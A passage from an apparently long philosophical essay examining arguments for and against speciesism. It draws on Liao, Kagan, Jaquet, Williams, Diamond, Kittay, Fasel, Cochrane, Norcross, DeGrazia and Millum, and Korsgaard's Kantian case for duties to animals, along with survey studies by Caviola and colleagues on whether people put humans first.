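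Jaquet offers a different argument against speciesism. We don't think that someone's interests matter less because of her skin colour or the shape of her body, and he thinks this is because such features are merely biological. Species is merely biological too, so it shouldn't make someone's interests matter less either. This argument is stronger than Singer's, but it does not apply to modal personism, which appeals to the mind that someone could have had.

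### Liao's genetic basis for moral agency

Matthew Liao's *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010) appeals to a being's physical makeup rather than to what it might have been. Liao proposes that a being has the rights of a typical adult if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, roughly the genes that direct the growth of a brain capable of it. The healthy newborn has these genes, and so does the man injured in infancy, since a brain injury does not change his genes. An animal that had them would have the same rights, so Liao is not relying on species as such. Scientists could in principle look for this genetic basis, unlike Hsiao's root capacity. An ordinary dog would not acquire it merely because a treatment had become available.

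The woman whose genes ruled out personhood is again the hard case. A defender can say that many genetic conditions leave the basis for moral agency in place and only stop that agency from developing. In Tay-Sachs disease, for example, nerve cells die because they lack one enzyme, though the genes that direct the brain's growth may be normal. This reply applies to some people, but not to a human who lacks the genes that build a brain. It is also hard to say which genes belong to the basis, since a brain needs genes that keep its cells alive as much as genes that build it. Liao offers the genetic basis as a sufficient condition for having rights, not a necessary one, so the woman might have rights on some other ground, but if that ground is her capacity to feel pain, pigs have it too.

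Liao's account also includes beings that many people would leave out. Like the account based on root capacities, it includes most human embryos, and infants with anencephaly if the cause was not genetic. Suppose a scientist put the whole set of genes into a pig embryo and then blocked their effect, so that the pig grew up like any other. The account would give this pig the rights of an adult human, but would give her littermates no rights on that ground. It is hard to see why genes that had no effect should matter so much more than the minds the littermates have.

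### Testing what people believe

Kagan used the example of Superman to show that most people are not speciesists. When Lex Luthor is killing Superman with Kryptonite, hardly anyone thinks that Superman's pain matters less because he isn't human. But Superman looks human, audiences already love him, and nobody has to choose between him and a human being.

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 Americans to imagine humans and chimpanzees with the same mental powers and capacity for pain, and to say which they should save from a fatal disease. When both had some language, some self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong, 78% favoured the human and 3% the chimpanzee. Even when the chimpanzee had these powers and the human did not, 66% favoured the human. A further study of 253 Americans included chimpanzees with minds as good as a typical human's or better.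 When the chimpanzee had the greater powers, 53% still favoured the human, 29% favoured the chimpanzee and the rest thought either choice equally right.

Another of their studies, with 559 participants, tested whether people judge individuals by what is normal for their species. Some participants read about the Atlans, an extraterrestrial species whose typical members reason as humans do, though a few are severely mentally disabled. Others read about Atlans whose typical members have only basic mental powers. Participants then chose between a human and an Atlan on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the Atlan), with 4 meaning they would flip a coin. If people followed species norms, they should have favoured a disabled Atlan from the rational species more than a healthy Atlan with the same powers from the other species. When the human had equally basic powers, the average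 answer was 3.02 for the disabled Atlan and 2.77 for the healthy one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result counts against Kagan's view, since a disabled member of a rational species presumably could have been a person, and against the claim that the argument from species normality describes how people ordinarily judge. It is not conclusive, because the researchers did not check whether participants had understood how capable each individual was, and they may have missed a small real difference. Individual capacity did affect the answers. When the human had basic powers and the Atlan from the rational species had advanced ones, the average answer was 4.03, which means that participants had almost no preference between the two on average.

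### Children and adults

Researchers have studied children to find out when people start to put humans first. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave 622 adults and children aged five to nine a choice between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, while most of the children would save ten pigs over one human. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 35% of the children in the first study chose the human, 28% chose the dog and the rest could not decide, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) reports a similar gap between Polish children and adults. In that research, both age groups favoured humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs, which we would not expect if they cared only about intelligence.

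Those studies left open whether children care less than adults about species or less about intelligence. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated the two with a story about a magical snowfall that long ago made some humans and some monkeys much smarter and others much less smart. Their descendants inherited the changes. Smart people and smart monkeys could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future, while the less smart could do none of these. All could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then imagined two sinking boats and chose which to save.

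The researchers tested 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children were between six and ten years old. The researchers scored each answer −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and 1 for saving the monkey. The table shows the average scores.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
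| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or equally less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The adults' judgements followed both species and capacity. They clearly preferred a person to an equally smart monkey, so species mattered to them in itself. But the preference nearly vanished when the monkey was smart and the person was not. The adults also tended to save the smarter of two people and the smarter of two monkeys. The children favoured humans less than the adults did in every row, though the gap between American children and adults in the fourth row was not statistically significant. Spanish children preferred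 the smarter of two individuals of the same species about as much as Spanish adults did, while American children showed no significant preference.

Modal personism does not fit the adults' answers well, because they favoured the people over the monkeys. A monkey who can speak and plan for the future seems to be a person, so on this view he should count as much as an equally smart human. And the less smart monkeys in the story could arguably have been smart if the snow had fallen differently, just as the less smart people could.

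The study has limits. The Spanish participants were a convenience sample from parks and a school, all the dilemmas were imaginary, and both countries are Western. The study also did not follow the same children as they grew up. When Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys, the difference between children and adults was no longer significant. In *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, adolescents scored higher than children on a measure of speciesism but adults did not, which complicates the idea of a steady rise with age.

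### Are most people speciesists after all?

In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) argues that people are speciesist. He cites a study in which 55% of participants favoured a human over Atlans, a rational species, and only about a third would flip a coin. He also says that 85% favoured a human over a newly discovered ape with similar mental abilities, but the study used monkeys. Both figures are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they also average over pairs in which the human and the other being had unequal mental abilities. Still, people also favoured a human over an Atlan when both had advanced minds, with an average answer of 3.09.

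Kagan could reply that people can save a human first without thinking that she counts for more, just as a father can save his own daughter first without believing that other children matter less. The 2022 research gives this reply some support, since many participants thought that a chimpanzee should put chimpanzees first, just as a human should put humans first. But others seemed to think that humans have greater value whoever is choosing. Jaquet also points out that Kagan meant his argument to show that people are not speciesists in either sense, including the sense of being loyal to our own species.

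Jaquet also rejects Kagan's definition of a speciesist as someone who thinks human interests count for more than those of all other beings. He imagines a white woman called Barb who treats black people badly but denies being a racist because she has nothing against Asians or Latinos. She is obviously a racist. By the same reasoning, a person could be a speciesist towards pigs while respecting Superman.

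One could also deny that people are speciesists by saying that they use species only as a rough guide to who is a person. Jaquet tests this by imagining glasses that make persons glow, and so identify them more reliably than species does. If people cared only about personhood, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans who did not glow as badly as they now treat animals. He thinks it much more likely that they would go on as before. On his account, people favour humans first and think of rationality only when asked for a reason. Nobody has tested his prediction, but it seems right, since few parents would think less of their baby for not glowing.

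### What such findings can show about morality

If Jaquet is right, many people who say they eat pigs because pigs cannot reason about right and wrong are not giving their real reason. The reason they give could still be a good one, since people can believe something from habit and later find a sound argument for it. Critics still have to answer the argument on its merits.

Even if most people turned out to be speciesists, that would not show that speciesism is correct. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, warns against that inference and thinks that research on popular belief is more useful for judging how far to trust an intuition. If an intuition comes from a process unrelated to moral truth, having it is poor evidence that it is correct. Hopster thinks this may apply to intuitions that favour humans, which benefit the people who hold them. Those people also tend to score higher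 on measures of racism, sexism and homophobia. These are reasons for suspicion, but the correlation does not show that favouring humans is itself a prejudice, and Hopster says that more work is needed.

The same Spanish children who were kinder to monkeys showed no significant tendency to save five less smart people over one smart person, whereas the adults did. If we don't think the children are wiser than adults about how much the number of lives matters, we should be slow to conclude that they see animals' moral worth clearly and that adults have learned to ignore it.

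Kagan's position is more vulnerable to these findings than most philosophers' would be, because his case for modal personism rests largely on intuitions he expected others to share. If people put humans first even when the other being is a person, their intuitions support a preference for humans as such. Modal personism also still lacks an explanation of why a life someone could have had should affect what we owe her now.

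## The view that being human matters in itself

Root capacities, species norms and missed possibilities are all ways of linking the faculty of reason to a woman who has never been able to reason. Humanists think that no such link is needed, and that her being human is enough reason for other humans to protect her. Jaquet would call this a direct defence of speciesism, because it appeals to species membership itself. His objection to indirect defences, which draw the line at species but give some other feature as the reason, does not apply to humanists. But they have to explain why being human matters, and to whom.

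### Williams on human loyalty

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, rejected the idea that humans are important to the universe, because he thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. But he thought that humans do matter more from the human point of view. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking what they are like. Williams thought that "it's a human being" is a reason to help them, and that it needs no further reason behind it.

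Williams's view weakens the ordinary defence of eating meat. He accepted that language, culture and technology set humans spectacularly apart from other animals, but he could not see what this had to do with eating them. An argument from these differences would have to claim that it is simply better for culture and technology to flourish than for other species to do the remarkable things they do. He thought this claim made sense only if the universe had preferences.

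He put the same question to Singer, asking why self-awareness and rationality should matter morally if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human should matter too, since we also value humanity. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau (2016) discusses in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that some things give us reasons whether or not we care about them, as the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it. Grau replies that if there are such reasons, one of them could be a reason to care about humans. That is possible, but the case for pain is easier to make, because anyone who has been in pain knows why it is bad for whoever feels it. There is no equally plain explanation of why species should matter.

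Williams also attacked some utilitarians' use of an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought that feeling all of it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness would much console someone who felt all the world's pain. He may be right, but this shows only that nobody could bear to feel it. A health minister can take into account the pain of patients she will never meet without feeling it, and people can do the same with a sow's pain.

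Williams imagined benevolent aliens to show that loyalty to one's species makes sense as an ethical idea. The aliens are better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to a loyalty we already have but rarely need to mention, because no other animal can think about its own species in this way. He ended by asking, "Which side are you on?", and Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right.

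Most people will feel more sympathy for the resisters than Singer does. But humans are the weaker party in this story, unlike on a pig farm. Williams himself noticed that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but oppose it in dominant ones.

### Diamond on what it is to see a human being

Cora Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, starts from the fact that we do not eat our dead, even those struck by lightning whose flesh would be first class, or our own amputated limbs. The usual reasons against killing or hurting people cannot explain this, since nobody has to be killed or hurt. Diamond's explanation is that a person is not something to eat. Someone who objects to meat only because animals suffer and die for it should be happy to eat a lamb hit by a car, and she thinks this shows how much such arguments leave out.

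Capacities do not explain our other customs either. We hold a funeral for a two-day-old baby but not for a puppy. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a pupil "Girl number twenty". Diamond thinks he fails to treat her as the kind of being that has a name, which is different from setting back her interests, as cheating her of an inheritance would. For Diamond, naming people, burying them and having duties to them help make up our idea of a human being. She thinks we do not first find out what humans are like and then work out that we owe them these things.

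This idea fully includes a woman who cannot reason. In a later essay that Grau quotes, Diamond says that a human life lived without the use of reason is still that person's human life, the only one they have, and that we may think of it as a particularly terrible human fate.

McMahan admits that a moral individualist will find it hard to justify our customs about the dead, but asks whether this counts against the theory or against the customs. Diamond is right that capacities do not explain these customs, but they may still help explain why killing is wrong. Killing a man takes away the rest of his life, which eating his corpse does not, so there may be a reason against killing him that doesn't depend on how we treat the dead. That reason may also apply to a pig, since killing it takes away the rest of its life.

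### Kittay on being some mother's child

Eva Kittay bases moral standing on social relations. Martinič (2025), in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*, quotes her definition of a social relation as a place in a web of relationships that get their meaning from social practices. Being someone's daughter, for example, brings duties and entitlements, and does not depend on what the daughter can do.

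Kittay's daughter, Sesha, has severe cognitive disabilities. She loves music and forms deep attachments to her family and carers. Kittay finds comparing Sesha with a dog senseless, and says that no dog or gorilla could be her daughter, however devoted to it she was. She extends this thought to everyone with the saying that we are all some mother's child. Each of us is a mother's child only because somebody looked after us. So even a man whom nobody loves now can claim the treatment due to a mother's child, which helps answer the objection that humans differ in their relationships.

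A piglet is also some mother's child, but Kittay would say that human parenthood has a meaning within human practices that a sow's care for her litter lacks. McMahan replies that humans with the most severe impairments cannot share our language and culture, and that some animals take part in our common life more than they can. Grau answers that these humans still belong to a kind that typically shares language and culture, and that belonging to it can matter. This answer resembles the argument from species normality, but Grau does not base anyone's moral standing on language or reason.

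Martinič accepts what Kittay says about disabled people and wants to extend her approach to animals. Jonathan Herring, in *The Value of Relationships*, also thinks that moral value comes from caring relationships, and that this is as true for animals as for humans. This extension works well for a family dog but less well for a sow whose keepers know her by a number, and who may need protection more than the dog does. If relationships were the only source of moral standing, people could reduce what they owe an animal by neglecting it.

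### Does humanism repeat the logic of racism?

Setiya, who rejects species personism, holds in *Humanism* that we have reasons to care about other humans that do not apply to animals. He also holds that humans have rights against us that animals lack, and that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as anyone else. The claim about reasons to care would be racist if "human" were replaced with "white".

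Simon Cushing develops this charge in *Against "Humanism"* (2003). He asks whether it would be murder to kill E.T., the intelligent and sentient film alien. Nearly all the students he asked thought so. Cushing concludes that species cannot determine who has the rights of a person, any more than race or sex can. This is a good argument against the view that only humans could have such rights, but a humanist need not hold that view. Grau claims only that being human is one of the things that can matter, and allows that an animal could have a status equal to a human's or higher.

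Steinbock argued that giving special care to our own species is not wrong, provided we meet our obligations to others. Cushing replies that if special care is all that protects humans who cannot reason, we would do nothing wrong by withdrawing it and experimenting on them. He adds that a white police officer who lets off speeding drivers only if they are white is less admirable than an officer who lets nobody off. Diamond, Kittay and Setiya avoid the first objection because they think we owe disabled humans protection. The police example is still a problem for anyone who thinks that favouring one's own group needs no defence.

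Williams replied to the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism by pointing out that few racists have treated "he's black" as a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who favour humans don't rely on such claims. Kittay likewise says that racism depends on attributing good traits to one group and denying them to another. She thinks that philosophers who sort individuals by their traits sound more like racists than she does. This may describe most racists accurately, but Savulescu observes that a racist could drop the claims about intelligence and appeal to race alone, and would be no less racist. Williams conceded that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference in structure.

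Williams also thought it significant that the only question about animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced, since black people can argue with him and have their own views about how to live together. Animals can't, so the two cases do differ. But the only question about newborn babies is also how we should treat them, and nobody infers that babies' interests count for less.

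McMahan allows that sharing a species might matter a little, but says it can hardly matter more than sharing a race, because both are biological relations. Grau answers that humanists use the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than any scientific account of species and richer than any genetic test. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thought we would not be much bothered, and that species therefore doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that we would not be much bothered, but thinks this is because we would still regard these people as human. A humanist could also regard Anomaly, the baby who has human parents but is the first of a new species, as human.

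The best reply to the charge also uses this everyday idea. Grau says that when someone boasts about his nation, people are likely to object that we are all human beings, and that they say much the same to racists. Diamond explains why such an appeal can work. She imagines a slaveholder whose neighbour frees his slaves on his deathbed. The slaveholder thinks his neighbour foolish, but would have thought him mad for freeing his cows. So he already recognises the slaves as people, and withholds from them part of what he knows people are due. Diamond also recalls that George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, could not bring himself to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers, because he saw him as a fellow creature and no longer as a "Fascist".

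If Diamond is right, loyalty to humanity helps to explain what is wrong with racism. But Diamond also says that the analogy with racism and sexism is "not totally mistaken", because human solidarity has a dark side too.

### Reasons for humans

Critics sometimes ask what an impartial judge would see in human beings. Humanists can answer that this is irrelevant, because the reasons they give are reasons for humans. Williams claimed only that humans matter more to us, and Setiya's thesis is also about what we have reason to do. A Martian might have no reason to put humans first and good reason to put Martians first. Similarly, strangers do not share a father's love for his daughter, but that is no criticism of his love. Diamond thinks it is a mistake to look for reasons to treat animals well that would move any rational being, however lacking in human sympathy. Her point applies equally to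 reasons for putting humans first.

A racist could also say that his reasons hold only for white people, so this reply cannot by itself answer the charge of racism. The humanist still needs the argument that racism denies people something they are due as fellow humans. Together, the two replies make a reasonable case that partiality towards humans is not just racism on a larger scale. But they defend only a reason for humans to favour humans, which does not show that a pig's suffering is less bad than a human's.

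### Owing humans more and owing animals nothing

Loyalty usually adds to what we owe some people without cancelling what we owe everyone else. A father may pay for piano lessons for his daughter and not for the neighbours' children, but he may not steal from the neighbours to do it. A humanist who wanted to defend factory farming would need a further argument that animals have no claim on us, or only a very weak one. The best-known humanists do not offer such an argument, and several of them object to how people treat animals.

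Williams thought that concern for animals was part of a humane outlook, and that critics of speciesism "quite often have a point about particular policies toward other animals". He disagreed with them about why those policies are wrong. Grau finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling and those against factory farming "utterly convincing". Setiya's claims are comparative, so the claim that humans have rights that animals lack is compatible with animals having some rights and with limits on how people may treat them.

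Diamond, a vegetarian, thought we can see animals as fellow creatures who share mortality and life on this earth with us, and that this view of them grows out of our idea of a human life. People see animals this way when they feed birds in winter, or feel that circus tricks are an indignity to an animal. This view usually goes together with eating animals, but also with the idea that people should hunt them fairly or raise them without mistreating them. It leaves no place for treating an animal as merely a stage in the production of meat. Diamond describes a friend who raised his own pigs, gave them quite a good life, and shot and butchered them with a neighbour's help. His children were involved, and the family talked and thought about it a good deal. She contrasts this with taking a chicken breast out of a supermarket freezer.

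Diamond argues by pointing out conflicts in people's existing attitudes. She quotes a vegetarian poem in which a child learns to "Kiss the hamster; skin the mink". She admits that this has no effect on someone who feels nothing for animals. But most people do feel something, and a person who defends eating pork by appealing to how humans naturally see one another also has to consider how humans naturally see a frightened pig.

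### Fasel's Species Membership Approach

Species membership can also be used to protect animals. In his 2024 book *More Equal Than Others*, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel proposed that the law should give animals basic rights according to their species, not their individual abilities. He calls this the Species Membership Approach. A chimpanzee would have certain rights because chimpanzees have the relevant capacities, and an injured chimpanzee who had lost those capacities would keep the rights.

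Fasel presents the approach as a middle way between two older positions, which he traces to an eighteenth-century French debate between Jean-Claude Delamétherie and Jean-Baptiste Salaville. The first, which he calls Aristocracy, reserves basic rights for humans. It protects every human but excludes animals with similar interests. The second, Meritocracy, bases rights on each individual's capacities. It can include animals, but it threatens human equality, and especially the rights of the most vulnerable humans. "Salaville's Challenge" is to extend basic rights to animals without undermining human equality.

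The approach resembles the argument from species normality, since both give an individual the standing that is usual for its kind. But Fasel does not claim that species has any deep moral importance. *Legal Pragmatism for Animals* (Sutherland, 2026) describes the approach as a form of pragmatism. Judges could not easily test every individual who came before them, and people will accept animal rights more readily if no human loses rights. Fasel chooses which species should have rights by asking whether their members have the relevant capacities, which he calls merit, and whether giving them rights is politically feasible, and great apes do well on both criteria.

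### The exchange in *Res Publica*

In 2026 the journal *Res Publica* published an exchange about the book. Alasdair Cochrane's *In defence of sentient rights* (2026) argues that species is as arbitrary a basis for rights as eye colour. He would give equal basic rights to every sentient being, because each has a stake in how its life goes. John Adenitire defends a similar theory.

In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2026) gives three reasons why such theories are unlikely to satisfy many supporters of human rights: they exclude some humans, they do not show that sentience is something a being either has or lacks, and they make rights depend on, and vary with, individual properties. But in an earlier reply to critics, *More Equal Than Others: A Response*, he called Cochrane's theory one of the most attractive arguments for including animals.

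Cochrane accepts that his theory excludes humans who have permanently lost all consciousness. He says there are very few of them, and that their families' interests and wider social values would still limit what others may do to them. He also agrees that a gorilla probably has richer experiences than a goldfish. But a being either has experiences or it doesn't, and he thinks equal rights depend on that, not on how rich the experiences are. This is a good answer to the worry about equality. The exclusion of some humans is harder to defend to people who believe that every human has rights, and Fasel is probably right that many of them would not accept it, though this does not show that Cochrane is wrong.

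Cochrane also doubts that the Species Membership Approach has the practical advantages Fasel claims. Judges could work from a list of sentient animals as easily as from a list of favoured species, and animal welfare laws already rely on such lists. He adds that the approach leaves open which capacities count as merit. Fasel mentions sentience and an interest in continued existence, but others would propose rationality or even a soul.

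Cochrane's most serious objection is that Fasel's approach leaves farm animals "out in the cold" because giving them rights would be politically difficult. Fasel's examples are mostly large, popular animals such as chimpanzees and elephants, but chickens, pigs and cows suffer in far greater numbers. Fasel hopes only to make the law less arbitrary than it is now, not ideal. Cochrane doubts that rights for apes would lead to rights for chickens, since people would learn from the law that apes have rights because they belong to the right species.

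Maneesha Deckha, a third contributor, objects that the approach reflects a human-first mindset and reinforces the privileges that some species already have. Fasel replies that the general theory does not put humans first. His book discusses giving human rights priority for a time, but he denies that this makes the theory objectionably human-centred. Anne Phillips, in *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, had raised a related worry that humans would decide which species get which rights, and that human rights might always prevail when they conflicted with an animal's.

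Fasel can fairly reply that humans make the laws under any theory, but Cochrane's objection about farm animals is harder to answer. If sentience is enough for merit, pigs qualify for at least some rights, and under this approach they have to wait for them only because so many people want to eat pigs.

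## Why moral reasoning or rational agency should bear on being wronged

Even if defenders of eating meat are right that every human has the faculty, including a newborn and a woman who has never been able to reason, and that no pig, cow or chicken does, it doesn't follow that people may hurt or kill pigs. Defenders also need a reason to think that nobody can wrong a being without the faculty, or that such wrongs matter much less. People who rely on the faculty often leave this reason out. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, says that defenders of animals face the odd problem that the literature, unlike that in many other debates, doesn't represent the opposing side well enough for them to know what they have to argue against.

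### Having duties and having claims

In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) considers this missing step a worse flaw in the ordinary defence than the problem of humans who cannot reason. He accepts that only a being that can respond to moral reasons is a moral agent. For example, an owner who understands dogs punishes hers for chewing a shoe to change its behaviour, not to condemn it. But this explains only who can do wrong, and Norcross sees no reason why a being that can't do wrong should count for less when others wrong it.

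He has heard students complain that humans carry the burdens of morality and get no extra consideration in return. He answers that humans have duties because they can have them, and that full status as a moral patient is "not some kind of reward for moral ...". He thinks this is no more unfair than real animals being moral patients when stuffed toys are not.

Norcross is right that the step is missing, but somebody might still supply it. A single capacity can make someone both responsible and vulnerable. Eyesight, for instance, lets a person drive but also makes it possible for headlights to dazzle them. So we have to consider separately what each proposed faculty would add. The table gives the best argument for each faculty and what that argument would affect if it succeeded.

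| Faculty | Best argument linking it to standing | Bearing on causing pain | Bearing on killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | We owe restraint to those who can show restraint towards us | Would apply | Would apply |
| Language | Only those who can claim or waive a right can have one | Mainly affects consent | Mainly affects consent |
| Awareness of oneself over time | Death destroys plans and cuts short a life story | Can add dread, but pain hurts without it | Makes death a greater loss |
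| Acting for reasons | Nobody may use a being that chooses its own ends merely as a tool | Adds the wrong of overriding a choice | Adds the same wrong |

### Moral reasoning and reciprocity

Norcross quotes the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who denied that reason makes us better or more perfect than other animals. She thought reason matters because it gives us more ways to cooperate and to settle conflicts without violence. This explains some differences in treatment. If a neighbour's tree drops branches on your shed, you can talk to the neighbour. That isn't possible with rats in your kitchen, so you may have to use force against them that would be wrong against the neighbour. But a sow in a pen is not in conflict with anyone, and she is there only because people bred her. Warren thought that animals have important rights, though weaker ones than humans have.

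Steinbock pointed out that humans, unlike animals, can return consideration. Norcross distinguishes several arguments one might build on this. One is that there is no point in being good to those who can't be good to you, but this concerns self-interest rather than what is right. He has often heard students say, even of cows and chickens, that the animals would eat us if they had the chance. A better argument is that reciprocity matters because cooperation benefits everyone. If "everyone" includes animals, their inability to cooperate is relevant to how we can benefit them, but gives no reason to ignore them. If "everyone" means only humans, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove.

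The most attractive version appeals to fairness. It holds that people who limit what they do for the sake of others have earned the same restraint from them. This seems right for shared work and taxes but wrong for violence, because a newborn has never restrained herself for anyone, and we don't think she has to earn her safety.

Korsgaard (2004) makes a related point in *Fellow Creatures* about Kant's test of whether your way of getting what you want would still work if everybody used it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails the test, since lenders would soon stop believing such promises. But stabbing and eating someone would work however many people did it. Korsgaard concludes that the test is good at detecting failures of reciprocity but bad at detecting plain violence. Since the test also misses violence against humans, passing it doesn't justify violence against animals.

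### Recognising and claiming rights

Cohen linked rights to the ability to recognise other people's just claims even when they go against one's own interest. Someone shows this ability when she returns an overpayment that nobody else has noticed. Cats and rats lack this ability, and Cohen thought their moral status was therefore very different from ours.

A right holds only against those who can recognise it, which is why a storm cannot violate anyone's rights. This is a condition on those who must respect the right, and it doesn't obviously apply to the holder. A baby can inherit a house years before she knows what property is, and her relatives wrong her if they sell it and keep the money.

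The philosopher Alan White argued from language instead. He thought that a being can have a right only if it makes sense to speak of that being claiming, demanding, insisting on, waiving or surrendering it. In his view, it makes no sense to say these things of an animal. Saying them of a baby or a comatose man makes sense but happens to be false, which White called a misfortune. His treatment of these humans resembles the argument from species normality, though it relies on language rather than biology, and it has the same weakness. Someone could accept his account of the word "right" and still say that a man who burns a pig for fun wrongs her.

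Being able to speak does make a moral difference, because a speaker can consent. If a woman agrees to a painful operation or a tattoo, her agreement can make it permissible to hurt her. A vet may hurt a pig for the pig's own good even though the pig can't consent, as a doctor may hurt a baby, but the pig's inability to consent doesn't give other people any more right to hurt her for their own benefit.

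A bolder argument is that thought requires language. Bauer and Svolba quote the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a thinking creature must be able to interpret the speech and thoughts of others. If he was right, a pig has no thoughts about her future and cannot wish to go on living. This might matter for killing, at least for someone who thinks killing is wrong because it frustrates such a wish. The argument would not apply to pain, because a newborn who cannot interpret anyone's speech still feels pain when she is burned.

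### Awareness of oneself over time

In *Moral Status*, a chapter on bioethics, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) base strong rights on what they call narrative identity. A being has it if she understands herself as lasting through time and as having something like a life story. They imagine Abe, a former college rower who has just become a father and wants above all to bring up his children. His country's Olympic team conscripts him and sends him far away to train. Even if the country gained more than Abe lost, this would badly damage the project he cares about most. DeGrazia and Millum think rights protect people like Abe from being sacrificed in this way.

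DeGrazia and Millum contrast Abe with imaginary creatures that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories or expectations. It would matter little to such a creature whether a future good came to it or to another. They therefore think we are allowed to accept a loss to one of these creatures for the sake of a greater gain to another, but not to do the same with people.

This is a better link than reciprocity because it identifies something that only a being with the faculty can lose. It works well for killing and long confinement. A person shut in a house for years usually loses more than a cat does, since she has plans and relationships that require her to leave.

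This argument works much less well for pain. A creature without a sense of the future may not care whether it or another creature enjoys tomorrow's meal, but it minds the pain it is in now. Self-awareness can make pain worse, as when a prisoner lies awake because he knows what will happen in the morning. It can also make pain easier to bear. A child old enough to understand that an injection will be over in a second has a comfort that a piglet lacks. DeGrazia and Millum themselves hold that equal pains count equally, whoever feels them.

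### Kant's respect for rational nature

The best-known argument from acting for reasons is Kant's, and Korsgaard's lecture explains what he meant by reason. A cat sees a mouse as something to chase, and chases it. A rational being also notices what she is inclined to do, and can ask whether she should do it. Korsgaard distinguishes this ability from intelligence. A puppy that learns to keep away from porcupines is intelligent, but it does not ask whether keeping away is justified.

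Kant thought that beings who can ask this question govern themselves by principles that they could will as laws for everyone. He called such a being an end in itself and said that we must never treat it merely as a means. On Korsgaard's reading, this rules out using someone in a way to which she could not possibly consent. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan uses the lender in this way, because the lender has no chance to agree to what is really happening.

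Kant held that animals are not ends in themselves and that our duties concerning them are really duties to humanity. Levine's *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* quotes Kant's example of a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but damages his own humanity. Kant approved of how the philosopher Leibniz carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it. He also thought people should kill animals only quickly and painlessly, and never for sport.

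Kant held that we have no duties to animals because he thought that a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that person's will, and that only a being who can make moral laws can constrain us in this way. Korsgaard stresses that he denied animals the special value of an end in itself because he thought they cannot put us under an obligation, not because he had compared the value of their lives with ours.

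### Korsgaard's extension to animals

Korsgaard accepts most of this and argues that Kant drew the wrong conclusion from it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The things we want, such as food and comfort, have no value in themselves before anyone wants them. We want them because they suit creatures like us.
2. A rational being cannot choose to pursue such things without taking them to be worth pursuing.
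3. In doing so, she treats what matters to her as important because she herself matters, and she expects others to respect this.
4. Much of what she claims for herself, such as not being tortured or eaten, concerns her good as an animal and not only her freedom to choose.
5. If she makes a law to protect this good, the law should also protect other animals, since they have such a good too.

The last step depends on distinguishing between making a law and having a claim under it, which Kant conflated. Laws against theft and murder protect foreigners who had no say in them. Korsgaard also imagines a state where only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. A woman could not have made this law, but she can hold a man to it. Similarly, only rational beings can make moral laws, but those laws can give animals claims against us. Our autonomy enables us to demand that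 others not torture us, but Korsgaard says it is "not the reason for the demand".

Korsgaard is surely right about pain. A woman with a toothache objects to more than its interference with her choices. Korsgaard considers the reply that only overriding someone's choice matters, since a rational person may choose to undergo pain for her own reasons. She answers that this ignores what our choices are about. People mostly choose to avoid pain, and doing so shows that they care about their own good as animals.

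Someone could still propose a narrower law that protected the animal good of rational beings only. This seems arbitrary, since being rational is not what makes a burn bad for us. But Korsgaard can't simply say so, because she agrees with Kant that nothing is a reason until we treat it as one. On that view, no prior fact about the badness of pain shows that the narrower law is mistaken. Someone who thinks pain is bad whatever anyone decides can reach her conclusion more easily.

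Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, says that Kantian ethics has "struggled terribly" to make room for obligations to animals, and calls Korsgaard's 2018 book a bold attempt to do so. According to Sebo (2019), Korsgaard had argued in earlier work that anyone who values anything must value all rational beings as ends, and the book extends this to all sentient beings.

Korsgaard does not rely on the argument from marginal cases. In the book, she objects that it treats a living thing as a heap of properties, as though taking reason away from a human would leave something like a dog. In the lecture, she says that infants and adults with severe intellectual disabilities are rational beings whose reason is undeveloped or works badly, though she does not defend this there. So she accepts much of the argument from species normality about who has reason, but still concludes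 that people can wrong a pig.

### Rules that rational agents would agree to

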